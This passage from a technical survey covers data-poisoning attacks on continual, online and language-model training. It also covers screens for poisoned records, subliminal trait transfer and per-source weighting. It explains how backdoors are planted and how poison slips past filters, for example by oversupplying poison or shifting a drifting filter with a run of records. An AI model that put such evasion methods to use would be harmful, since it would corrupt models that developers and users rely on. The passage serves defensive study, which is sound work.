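Blurring a task does untargeted damage. Other attacks use new data to make the model forget one earlier task while leaving the rest intact, which makes the loss harder to notice.

Han and colleagues give their attacker the current model and every task's training data. The attacker trains a second network to add small changes to the new task's images. After each simulated update of the model, this network learns to increase the model's error on the target task while keeping the model's outputs on the other old tasks nearly unchanged. The team tested the attack on five permuted MNIST tasks, each showing handwritten digits with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed order. When the poison in task 5 targeted task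 1, accuracy on task 1 fell from 90.3% on clean data to 60.1% with EWC, and from 91.0% to 51.9% with Synaptic Intelligence (SI), a similar method.

The other tasks hardly changed. The new task, the only one a developer without old data could test, scored 96.2% with EWC, compared with 97.0% without the attack. Random noise in the images lowered accuracy on task 1 much less, to 86.6%, so the damage came mainly from the attacker's optimisation. The attack's effects were weak and unstable on split MNIST, where each task has a different pair of digits. With EWC, accuracy on the target task fell only from 43.2% to 38.3%, and with SI, accuracy on some other tasks rose or fell by more than ten points. Han and colleagues attribute this to shapes that different digits share. When tasks are related, an attacker may find it hard to erase one without affecting the others.

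Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, used much less poison, between 1% and 5% of the data for the last two of five tasks. Their simplest attack adds examples from an old task with wrong labels. Their other attack leaves the labels correct and alters images from the new task until they affect the weights in nearly the same way:

$$\nabla_w\,\ell(x'_{\text{new}},y_{\text{new}})\approx\nabla_w\,\ell(x_{\text{old}},y_{\text{wrong}})$$

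Training on an altered new image with its correct label pushes the model to forget the old task if the image's gradient matches the gradient from an old image with a wrong label. A person who checks the altered image and its label sees nothing wrong.

The table shows accuracy on the old task with 5% poison. The data is rotation MNIST, in which each task shows the digits at a different angle.

| Data | EWC | SI |
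|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.2% | 54.5% |
| Altered images, attacker has the model | 55.7% | 42.4% |
| Altered images, attacker lacks the model and its design | 59.6% | 47.0% |
| Old examples with wrong labels | 33.0% | 21.4% |

When the model was trained with SI, an attacker without access to it still did more than half as much damage as one with access, by using a substitute model trained on other samples of the old task. With EWC the effect was smaller, and when only 1% of the images were altered it was within the margin of error. Wrong labels did far more harm than altered images, and they require no model, only some examples from the old task. They are also easier to find, because anyone who looks can see that the label contradicts the image.

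### Stored and generated examples

Much of this damage depends on the absence of old data, so it can be reduced by *replay*, in which the developer stores a sample of each task's data and mixes it into later training. Pawlak and colleagues repeated their attack with 2,000 stored images. On CIFAR-10 with one class blurred, the damage no longer spread to other tasks: accuracy changed by −0.1 points on the earlier tasks and by +0.5 on the later ones. Accuracy on the poisoned task still fell, and average accuracy dropped from 79.1% to 71.3%. In terms of the formula above, the stored images restore a clean gradient from the old classes at every step.

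They warn that this result overstates the benefit of replay. Their attacker poisons only one task, so every stored image from an earlier task is clean. A supplier who contributes to several tasks could get poison into the store, and the developer would then replay it at each later update. Developers should therefore fill the store from data they have checked, record which supplier each example came from, and remove a supplier's examples if they later reject its data.

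Some methods train a generator to imitate old examples instead of storing them. Liu and Ditzler found that these imitations made the model more vulnerable to poisoning, although they had expected them to protect it. With deep generative replay, accuracy on the first rotation MNIST task fell from 93.3% to 49.6% when mislabelled old examples made up 1% of the data for the last two tasks. EWC, which uses no replay, scored 60.8% under the same attack. One possible reason is that deep generative replay uses the previous model to label the imitations, so if poison in task 4 has damaged that model, the imitations for task 5 get wrong labels too.

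The effect varied widely between datasets. On a version of CIFAR-10, the same 1% lowered the first task's accuracy only from 78.3% to 76.9%. The two replay studies also used different attacks, so they do not show that storing real examples would protect a model against Liu and Ditzler's mislabelled data. Real examples with trusted labels would at least contradict the wrong labels, while imitations can repeat the model's mistakes.

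### Attackers who adapt as the model learns

The attackers described so far prepare a single poisoned batch. If a model updates after every few records, an attacker who can watch it may instead choose each poisoned record in response to the last update. Research on these attacks began with very simple models.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, assumed an attacker who knows the whole stream in advance, including its order, the training settings and any defences, and can alter a limited number of records. They trained linear classifiers on streams of 400 records. The attacks were more effective than ones that ignored the order of the data, and the best positions for the poison depended on the learning rate. A rough formula explains this. If the training objective includes a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on large weights, the influence of record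 $i$ on the final model is approximately

$$\eta_i\prod_{s>i}(1-\lambda\eta_s)$$

The first factor is the size of the step that record caused, and the product is the part of that step that remains after all the later ones. With one of the constant learning rates in the study, the first of 400 records has about 45% of the influence of the last. With a rate that falls in proportion to $1/t$, the first has more than 200 times the influence of the last. Later records also correct earlier errors, which makes old influence fade faster, and the formula leaves this out. It still matches where the attacks on the final model concentrated, which was at the end of the stream for a constant rate and at the start for a fast-falling one.

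Models trained with the fast-falling learning rate were also the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri conclude that no model should depend heavily on a few records. They suggest, but did not test, using the average of the weights from the second half of training instead of the latest weights. Operators can use the positions to decide which records to inspect most closely.

Few attackers could know the future of a stream. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped that assumption and treated poisoning as a control problem, like steering a vehicle. At each step $t$ the attacker sees the model $w_t$ and the incoming record $z_t$, and replaces the record with $a_t$. The aim is to minimise

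$$\sum_t\gamma^t\left[k\,g_{\text{goal}}(w_t)+g_{\text{change}}(z_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $g_{\text{goal}}$ measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, $g_{\text{change}}$ measures how much the attacker altered the record, $k$ balances the two, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. The attacker guesses the future by sampling from past records, plans a series of changes, makes only the first, and then plans again.

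In a small example, this attacker's total cost was 1,265, compared with 1,256 for one who knew the future data and 3,643 for no attack. Keeping future data secret therefore gave almost no protection. A "greedy" attacker, who minimised only the immediate cost, reached 3,372, little better than no attack. The planner made large changes early to move the model quickly, then small ones to keep it there, so an operator is most likely to notice such an attack at its start.

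The experiments cover only logistic regression and a clustering method, on data with at most 30 dimensions. The theory also assumes that records keep coming from the same distribution. In a sequence of different tasks, past records predict future ones much less well, so the planner's advantage would probably shrink.

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied an attacker who changes labels instead of inputs. For a linear model and very large batches, they found that the weights settle at a point between the correct weights $w_{\text{true}}$ and the attacker's target $w_{\text{target}}$:

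$$w=(1-d)\,w_{\text{true}}+d\,w_{\text{target}},\qquad d=\frac{1}{1+C}$$

Here $C$ is how heavily the attacker penalizes altering labels, so a stronger attack has a lower $C$. If the attacker wants every answer reversed, $w_{\text{target}}=-w_{\text{true}}$ and the weights become $(1-2d)\,w_{\text{true}}$. A linear classifier's answer depends only on the sign of its score, so every answer is correct while $d$ is below one half and wrong once $d$ passes it. An operator who watches only accuracy would see no warning before the answers flip, even though the weights had moved almost halfway to the target.

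Smaller batches make the change more gradual but the attack stronger. At $C=1$, the formula for greedy attacks gives $d=0.55$ for batches of ten records and $d=0.75$ for single records. Larger batches therefore offer some protection, but they slow updates. Margiotta and colleagues saw similar patterns in deeper image classifiers. They also found that greedy attacks can nearly match an attacker who knows the future data, contrary to the earlier result. Their greedy attacker first uses past data to calibrate how much weight to give the next step, which may explain the difference. An effective adaptive attack may therefore not need computationally intensive planning.

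### Which of these attackers are realistic

| Study | Access to the model | Data the attacker knows | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawlak and colleagues | None | One task | Most images of some classes in that task |
| Liu and Ditzler | Full, partial or none | Examples of the target task and the new tasks | 1–5% of two later tasks |
| Han and colleagues | Full | All tasks | All images in the new task, slightly |
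| Wang and Chaudhuri | Full | The whole stream, including its future | A limited number of records |
| Zhang and colleagues | Full | The stream so far | Any record, as it arrives |
| Margiotta and colleagues | Full, for the greedy attack | The stream so far | Labels, as they arrive |

Pawlak and colleagues' attack needs no technical skill and is realistic wherever one supplier provides all the data for a task. An ordinary supplier could also produce Liu and Ditzler's mislabelled examples, provided the old task used public data or something similar. Both attacks leave visible traces, in the image quality or the labels.

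Changing any record in transit is harder, because the attacker must control the collection system or supply the whole stream. Signed deliveries would expose an outsider's changes. Few people outside the developer's staff have continuous access to the weights, though such access is more plausible when the developer publishes every version of the model or starts from a public model that the attacker can train in the same way. Wang and Chaudhuri justify their strong assumptions by arguing that secrecy is a poor basis for security and that attackers can often reconstruct a model's settings. That is a good reason to test defences against such an attacker, but the damage this attacker causes is an upper estimate of what most suppliers could do.

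None of these experiments trained a language model, so their accuracy losses are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a chatbot that learns from new data every month. The order of the data matters in language models too. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, later clean examples removed the backdoor, but in a stream, enough clean data may not arrive before users get the next version. In the example inventory, user feedback makes up the whole monthly update. Mixing in checked preference pairs from earlier training would reduce the share any one user controls and provide examples that counteract some kinds of poison. This is a sensible precaution given the image experiments, but the developer would have to measure how well it works on the actual model. The old pairs also offer little protection on subjects they do not cover.

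## Screening individual records as they arrive

Developers also need record-level screens to check for harmful content, which hashes and signatures cannot detect. Each screen scores every record and flags those beyond a threshold. *Recall* is the share of poisoned records that the screen flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean records that it flags. A stricter threshold raises both because it flags more records.

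The table lists the main kinds of screen, from cheap to costly.

| Screen | What it computes | What it assumes about poison | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and duplicates | Rules on length, language and layout, and matches with other records | It is malformed or repetitive | Almost nothing |
| Outlier distance | Distance from typical records | It lies far from clean data | A short calculation, plus a small model to turn text into numbers |
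| Loss or gradient size | How improbable a model finds the record, or how strongly the record would change the model | It surprises the model | One pass through a model, or two for gradients |
| Clustering of representations | Groups or unusual directions in a model's internal activity | It forms a group of its own | One pass, plus comparison with other records |
| Effect on a trusted reference set | Whether training on the record would raise the error on checked data | It does harm that the reference set can measure | Two passes or more, often after a trial training run |
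| Review by a language model | A judgement of the content | A careful reader would object to it | One or more answers from a large model |

### False alarms when poison is rare

Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 2,500 poisoned ones, as many as Hu and colleagues used in their smallest dose of rare-string poison. A screen with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 2,475 of them and lets 25 pass. It also flags about 1 million clean documents. If $\pi$ is the share of poison in the data, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged documents that are really poisoned is

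$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}\approx 0.25\%$$

or about one in 400. A developer who drops everything the screen flags loses 1% of the corpus, which is affordable unless the false alarms fall mostly on material the model needs, such as text in a rare language. Human review is not affordable. At two minutes per document, it would take about 33,000 hours, or nearly 17 years of full-time work for one person.

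The same screen would be much more useful on fine-tuning data. One of Sanderson and colleagues' SFT datasets contained 90 poisoned records among 24,500. The screen would flag 89 of those and 244 clean records, and one person could read all 333 in about 11 hours.

A second screen can make it feasible to review a large corpus. If two screens with the same error rates make their mistakes independently, and the developer reviews only the documents that both flag, there are about 12,450 documents to review, which takes 415 hours. But the number of poisoned documents that pass doubles to 50. In practice, two screens often make the same mistakes, because both flag unusual but harmless text.

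In the pretraining experiments described earlier, every successful backdoor used more than the 25 documents that pass a single screen. But an attacker who expects to lose 99% of the poison can submit 25,000 documents so that 250 pass, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall. Few of the screens below come close to 99% recall on language-model data, and those that do have been tested against only a narrow range of attacks.

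### Format and duplicate checks

The filters that Graf and colleagues tested hardly distinguished poisoned comments from ordinary ones, and removing duplicate documents made no difference. Document-level deduplication compares entire pages, so it treats two pages with the same comment as different if their articles differ. Comparing paragraphs would catch copied comments, but not ones that make the same claim in different words.

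Checks that compare training data with known text have a similar gap. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the attacker poisons a benchmark's test questions, and a developer uses a language model to generate new training examples from them, then removes any that closely resemble the original questions. The backdoor's attack success rate was still at least 90%, apparently with one attempt per prompt. This is unsurprising, because the removal step was meant to keep test questions out of the training data, not to catch poison, but it shows that a backdoor can survive after its original wording has gone.

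Simple checks work on crude poison. *Winter Soldier* (2025) made no attempt to make its poisoned pretraining text look natural, and an ordinary quality classifier rated every sample as low quality. Developers should run these checks first because they take very little compute, but passing them is weak evidence that a document is safe.

### Distance from normal data

Research on outlier filters for streams began with simple classifiers. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) tested three filters on models that update after every record. Each record has inputs $x$ and a positive or negative label $y$. The average inputs of the two classes in a clean starting set are $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, and $\mu_y$ is the average for the record's own label.

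| Filter | Accepts a record if |
|---|---|
| Norm limit | $\lVert x\rVert\le R$ |
| Distance to centroid | $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert\le\tau$ |
| Slab | $\lvert(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top(x-\mu_y)\rvert\le\tau$ |

The norm limit rejects only records with very large values. The centroid filter measures a record's distance from its class average in every direction, while Slab measures it only along the line between the two class averages, where a shift confuses the classes most. The centroid and Slab filters were each used together with the norm limit.

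The team trained logistic regression models on four datasets: breast cancer records, two sets of small images, and film reviews. The attacker knew the filter and its threshold. In the first test, the attacker also knew the whole stream and added 80 to 200 records to reverse the classifier's answers. The norm limit was the weakest defence. The team proved that an attacker can bring the model within a distance $\epsilon$ of any target against it, using a number of records that grows only in proportion to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Slab was the strongest defence and could stop the attacks while accepting 70–80% of the clean records.

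In the second test, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream at random positions and did not know what would come next. Slab again worked best. Error rates were usually lowest when the filter accepted 70% or 90% of clean records, because a stricter filter left the model too little to learn from. The false-alarm rates at these settings are 30% and 10%. A developer with plenty of data could accept those rates, but having people review the rejected records would be impractical.

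The difficulty of the task also mattered. Wang and colleagues compared two artificial tasks in which the only defence was a norm limit and the attacker added one record for every ten clean ones. When the input was a single number whose sign gave the label, the attacker could not cause errors on more than 10% of the clean records. When the input had 10,000 dimensions and each clean record carried information about only one of them, the attacker could almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean records, because each one corrected too little of the damage. Language is probably closer to the second task, since one document teaches a model little about most subjects.

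The team also analysed a defence in which the attacker supplies inputs but someone else labels them. Independent labels can make an attack impossible or hardly slow it down, depending on the attacker's supply of inputs whose correct labels push the model the wrong way. The team did not test this defence on real data.

Outlier filters do poorly on recent language-model data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, meant to make a model reveal other contributors' data, with 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. It ran three outlier detectors on the questions, the answers or both, and most of these combinations caught no poisoned examples. The best combination caught 39% of them, and about 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Another caught 40%, but only 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, no better than picking at random, so the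 two would look equally good if only recall were reported.

### Filters that drift with their data

Wang and colleagues computed the class averages from clean data that the attacker could not change. An operator may prefer to update the filter from the stream so that it adapts to legitimate changes in the data, but this lets an attacker shift what the filter accepts.

Take a filter for a single number. It keeps a running mean $m$, which starts at 0, and accepts any record $x$ within a distance of 1. After accepting a record, it updates the mean:

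$$m\leftarrow m+0.01\,(x-m)$$

Clean records all lie at 0. The attacker always places poison at the edge, at $m+1$, so each poisoned record raises the mean by 0.01. Each clean record pulls the mean back by 1% of its current value. If 5% of records are poisoned and spread evenly through the stream, the two effects balance when

$$0.05\times0.01=0.95\times0.01\,m$$

which gives $m\approx0.05$. The filter has barely moved.

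The filter fails if the poisoned records arrive in a row, with no clean ones between them to pull the mean back. After 101 records, the mean has risen from 0 to 1.01. Clean records are now more than 1 away from the mean, so the filter rejects them. Rejected records don't affect the mean, so the filter doesn't recover when the attack stops. In a stream of 10,000 records, those 101 make up only about 1%, whereas 5% had almost no effect when spread out. A supplier who sends records in one delivery can produce such a run without access to anything else.

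A smaller step slows this down. With a step of 0.001, the attacker needs 1,001 records, but the filter also follows honest changes ten times more slowly. A better remedy is a fixed trusted reference, a set of records that the operator has checked and that incoming data cannot change. The 101 records would then not move the filter, and it would reject any poison more than 1 away from the clean records, though poison just inside that limit would still pass.

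A fixed reference becomes outdated when legitimate data changes, for example when users start asking about a new product. The operator should then check a sample of the new records before adding them to the reference. Screens that use a model to score records can also drift, because a model that has trained on poison will score similar poison as less unusual. Scoring each batch with a fixed, trusted checkpoint avoids this.

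### Loss and gradient size

A model's loss on a record measures how improbable the model finds it. For text, researchers usually report perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_0,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. Strings of random characters have a high perplexity, so this screen can find gibberish and some unusual triggers. Its weakness is fluent poison.

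*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) measured the perplexity of biased answers that a dishonest vendor might sell for instruction tuning. The biased answers averaged 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean answers, so a filter that removed the highest-perplexity text would have discarded clean data first. Filtering out unusually low perplexity instead would remove a lot of legitimate SFT data, because much of it, including Olmo 3's, is written by language models, and such text tends to have low perplexity.

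Perplexity screening did little better on reasoning traces. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) compared 100 poisoned traces with 100 clean ones, and a threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones. At those rates, screening the corpus of 100 million documents would discard 18 million clean documents and miss 2,125 of the 2,500 poisoned ones.

The size of a record's gradient measures how strongly one training step on it would change the weights. It usually takes more computation than the loss, because it requires a backward pass through the model as well as a forward pass. Both scores can miss a poisoned record if the model already gives its tokens a high probability, because the loss and the gradient are then both small.

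The pattern within a gradient may reveal more than its size. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute each record's gradient for the model's output layer and break part of it down into independent directions of change. They take the strengths of the 16 strongest directions, scale them to sum to 1, and call the results $p_j$. The score is

$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j$$

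It is close to 0 if nearly all the change lies in one direction and equals 1 if the change is spread equally over all 16. Zhao and colleagues argue that training on a clean record mostly reinforces what the model already does, while training on a poisoned one must also link the trigger to the response, which spreads the change over more directions.

### Clusters in a model's internal representations

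A model turns the text of each record it processes into lists of numbers called internal representations. Poisoned records that share a trigger or response may have similar representations even if their wording differs. Spectral signatures, a 2018 method, finds the direction in which the representations vary most and flags records that lie far out along it.

This requires enough poison to create such a direction. If a share $p$ of the records is poisoned and their average representation is a distance $d$ from the clean average, the poison adds variance of

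$$p\,(1-p)\,d^2$$

along the line between the two averages. To stand out, this has to be larger than the natural variance of clean records in their most variable direction, $\sigma^2$. With 10% poison, $d$ must be more than about $3.3\sigma$. With 2,500 documents in 100 million, it must be more than $200\sigma$, which is implausible for ordinary prose. Screening each source separately can help, because one supplier's poison makes up a larger share of that supplier's data. If poison is the majority in a delivery, however, the clean records look like the outliers.

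Zhao and colleagues compared their gradient score with CUBE, which clusters internal representations, and GraCeFul, which clusters gradients. They used Llama-2-7B and four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the records poisoned. The table gives the range of results for four kinds of trigger on one dataset, WebQA. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published recall and F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flagged records that are poisoned.

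| Screen | Recall | False-alarm rate | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 100% | 20–23% | 260 seconds |
| GraCeFul | 89–90% | About 0% | 200 seconds |
| GradSentry | 100% | 8–10% | 100 seconds |

All three reduced the backdoor's attack success rate on WebQA to zero. GraCeFul did this despite missing about one poisoned record in nine, so a screen does not always need to catch every poisoned record. That result depends on how many records the backdoor needs, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a few remaining poisoned records may be enough for it to work.

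GradSentry takes 20–50 milliseconds per record on a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, one machine would need between 23 and 58 days to screen 100 million records, and more time if the documents were longer. A large developer could manage that much computation, but at a false-alarm rate of 8–10%, GradSentry would remove 8 to 10 million clean documents.

The test conditions also favoured the screen. All four attacks added the same fixed text to the answers, which gives poisoned records an unusually consistent effect on the output layer. The tests covered poison shares from 1% to 90%, and even the lowest is 400 times the share in the pretraining example. GradSentry sets its threshold at the gap between two peaks in the scores, one from clean records and one from poisoned records. At the share in the pretraining example, the poisoned records would not form a visible peak, and the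 method would fall back on a preset threshold.

Reported results are better for other kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for multimodal data, such as images paired with text. Across 19 poisoned datasets, the filter caught an average of 98.4% of the poison with 5.4% false alarms, while the best competing filter caught 46.9% with 23.0% false alarms. The developers ran these tests themselves, and their filter's false-alarm rate reached 16.2% for one attack. A filter for paired data can check whether an image matches its caption, which is not possible with plain text.

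### Effect on a trusted reference set

A more direct approach asks whether training on a record would make the model worse at something the developer cares about. The developer keeps a trusted reference set and computes the model's error on it, $L_{\text{ref}}$. One training step on record $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes this error to approximately

$$L_{\text{ref}}(w-\eta g_z)\approx L_{\text{ref}}(w)-\eta\,g_{\text{ref}}\cdot g_z$$

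where $g_z$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ are the gradients on the record and the reference set. If they point in similar directions, the product is positive and the record helps. If it is negative, the record raises the error. Influence functions are a more elaborate version. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) defines them as estimates of how a model's output would change if someone added or removed a training example.

The reference set largely determines what this screen can find. If no reference example contains a backdoor's trigger, training on a poisoned record may hardly change the error on the reference set, so the record looks harmless. The method is better at catching availability attacks and bias on subjects the set covers.

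In *f-INE* (2025), researchers added biased instructions to LIMA, a small instruction dataset, to make a model more negative about a politician. They trained the model on the poisoned data and ranked every record by its influence on the model's answers to test questions about that politician. The top 20% of the ranking contained over 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for an earlier method. A defender would not normally know which subject the test questions should cover.

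*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports higher recall on text summarisation data, where some of the poison paired positive documents with negative summaries. The top 20% of records by influence contained 87–89% of the poison, and the top 10% contained 71–73%. The researchers use this ranking only to choose candidates for a second filter that examines meaning, which is sensible because most records in the top 20% are clean when poison is rare.

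Both studies trained a model on the poisoned data before ranking the records. To use this method on a stream, an operator would have to train a temporary copy of the model on each delivery and score the records before deciding whether to train the real model on them. This makes it one of the more compute-intensive screens, but it is practical for small batches such as monthly user feedback.

### Review by a language model

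A language model can read each record and judge whether it is accurate, safe and relevant. If documents average 500 tokens, reviewing 100 million of them means reading 50 billion tokens, so this method is better suited to SFT and preference data, or to records that a less compute-intensive screen has flagged.

Language models have performed poorly as judges of individual examples. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, a language model judged each example on relevance, safety and privacy, among other criteria, and caught about 4% of the poison. The examples it flagged were no more likely to be poisoned than examples picked at random. *Thought-Transfer* also found that language models could not reliably separate poisoned reasoning from clean reasoning. In both cases, the judge saw one example at a time, but the poisoned examples were plausible and the harm came from what the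 trained model learned from many of them.

Giving the reviewer more information helps. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an agent that examines a whole fine-tuning job and can read the dataset and question the model before and after training. It caught 50% of malicious jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate, better than the other detectors in the study, but the researchers acknowledge that attackers could still often evade it. The agent also needs a trained model to question, so it cannot replace a check on records as they arrive.

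### Subliminal learning

All these screens look for a sign of poison in the record. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that text generated by a model can pass on a trait to a model trained on it, even when the trait is not visible in the text. They called this effect subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the answers made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers, train a "student" model on them, and ask it for its favourite animal. The student often names the teacher's animal, although the answers it was trained on contain only numbers.

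Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarise it, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, provided both started from the same model. A simplified version shows why. Let $\Delta$ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights, and let $J$ describe how the model's outputs change when its weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

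$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right)=\eta\left\|J\Delta\right\|^2\ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative, whatever the inputs. The argument requires a shared starting model. Otherwise, the student has a different $J$ and the overlap can have either sign. The argument also covers only a small step, so it does not determine how strong the trait will be after full training.

Later experiments show that a shared starting model makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small models from the Pythia and OLMo families on teachers' number lists, using many training settings. They counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any comparison student did, where the comparison students were trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The last column gives the median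 rise in probability among the counted students only.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so these results may overstate the risk in ordinary use. Most of the traits were preferences for animals.

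The effect also depends on the prompt and the training method. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. In one setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instruction before each conversation) as training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. A test with only one system prompt could therefore miss the trait. They found no effect when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, nor in Llama 3.1. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in the smallest Pythia model when they trained all its weights, so full training is not a reliable defence.

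Part of the signal can be statistical. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher had used each one at the start of its answers. In Pythia, 40–92% of the transfer remained, compared with 5–36% in OLMo. No single list is suspicious in that case, but the whole dataset differs from one that an unbiased model would write. A defender with a trusted model could detect this by using it to generate a second dataset and comparing the two. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal in those models seems to depend more on the numbers' order.

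Researchers have also tried removing the signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that transfer depends on a small set of tokens where teachers with different traits would choose differently. Ignoring these tokens during training removes most of the effect but, according to Egan and colleagues, requires knowing which trait to look for. They instead look for the trait in the changes to the student's weights, an approach this report covers with other tests of weight changes.

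An attacker can use the same principle with ordinary text. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that worked whichever model wrote the data and whichever model trained on it. The attack survived 11 defences that filter or alter the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. Ordinary text can carry more meaning than lists of numbers, so some of this transfer may come from subtle content rather than a signal specific to one model.

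In another common training method, the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, even after they removed text that mentioned bears. Screening the text cannot find a signal that exists only in the teacher's probabilities. When data or a training signal comes from a model, the inventory should also name that model's base model, and the developer should test the student for unwanted traits even when every record looks clean.

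## Limiting how much any one source can change the model

Some poisoned records look just like clean ones, so no screen will catch them all. A developer can also limit how much each source changes the model, which doesn't require knowing which records are poisoned.

### Caps, mixing and waiting

The simplest limit is a cap on each source's share of the data. The developer has to apply it to every stage as well as to the total. Otherwise, the contractor in the example inventory would meet a 1% cap on the total while supplying all the preference data.

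If the other sources in a stage supply $R$ records, a cap of $c$ allows one more source to supply at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\,R$$

With a 20% cap and 40,000 records from other sources, a single source can contribute at most 10,000 records. A 20% cap also requires at least five sources for the stage. The cap should apply within each class or subject as well, because Pawlak and colleagues' blurring attack worked only when one supplier provided nearly all the examples of a class.

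The developer also needs to limit the number of records from each source, since a small percentage of a large dataset can still be enough to plant a backdoor. A limit of ten ratings per account would force an attacker with 100 poisoned ratings, as in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, to open ten accounts, which is an obstacle only if accounts are hard to get.

Caps on each supplier's data do little if the developer trains on each delivery separately, because one supplier then provides all the data for an update. If five suppliers deliver 10,000 records each, the developer can wait for all five deliveries and mix them, so that each supplier provides 20% of the data in every update. The other 80% then counteracts general damage, but it protects much less against a backdoor, because the other suppliers' records don't contain the trigger.

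New suppliers can start with a low cap that rises as their deliveries pass checks. This gives the developer time to investigate each supplier and compare its data with that of others. A patient attacker can send clean records first, so the waiting period makes an attack take more time and effort but doesn't prevent it. Apart from Pawlak and colleagues' replay experiments, the evidence for these measures comes from what attacks have achieved rather than from tests of the measures.

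### Weighting sources by their distance from trusted data

Instead of giving every source the same cap, a developer can give less weight to sources that look unreliable. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, do this with a small trusted reference set. They define the distance between source $i$ and the reference set as

$$d_i=\max_h\left|L_i(h)-L_{\text{ref}}(h)\right|$$

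where $L_i(h)$ is the error of model $h$ on the source's data, $L_{\text{ref}}(h)$ is its error on the reference set, and the maximum covers every model of the kind the developer plans to train. A source is far away if some model does well on one dataset and badly on the other. The developer then chooses weights $\alpha_i$, which add up to 1, to minimise

$$\sum_i\alpha_i d_i+\lambda\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}}$$

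where $m_i$ is the number of records from source $i$. The first term favours sources close to the reference set, and the second penalises relying on too few records. If $\lambda$ is very large, every record counts equally. If it is close to zero, the nearest source gets all the weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight per record:

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i}\propto\max(0,\ \mu-d_i)$$

The cutoff $\mu$ depends on $\lambda$ and on the other sources, and any source farther away than $\mu$ gets no weight.

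Konstantinov and Lampert prove that, with high probability, the trained model's error on data like the reference set exceeds the lowest possible error by at most $2\sum_i\alpha_i d_i$ plus terms that shrink as the amount of data grows. Here the $d_i$ are the true distances, which the developer can only estimate. The proof doesn't require most sources to be honest. Colluding sources cannot make each other look normal, because the method compares each source only with the reference set.

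One experiment used animal photographs split into a reference set and 59 sources of 500 images each. Six kinds of corruption were tested, including blurred images and shuffled labels. With 50 of the sources corrupted, the method did significantly better than training on all the data in 468 of 510 comparisons and never did significantly worse. Methods that trained a model on each source and took the median of those models failed once well over half the sources were corrupted. All the models were linear classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about large neural networks.

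The method can also discard honest data. In another experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert used 100 reviews of one book as the reference set and 100 reviews of each of ten other products as the remaining sources. As they replaced the other books among those ten with products such as USB drives and mobile apps, the method's error approached that of a model trained on the reference reviews alone. Nobody had tampered with the other 1,000 reviews, but they barely improved the model. This weighting is reasonable for a classifier of book reviews, but in a general language model with a mostly English reference set, it would penalise an honest supplier of Swahili text.

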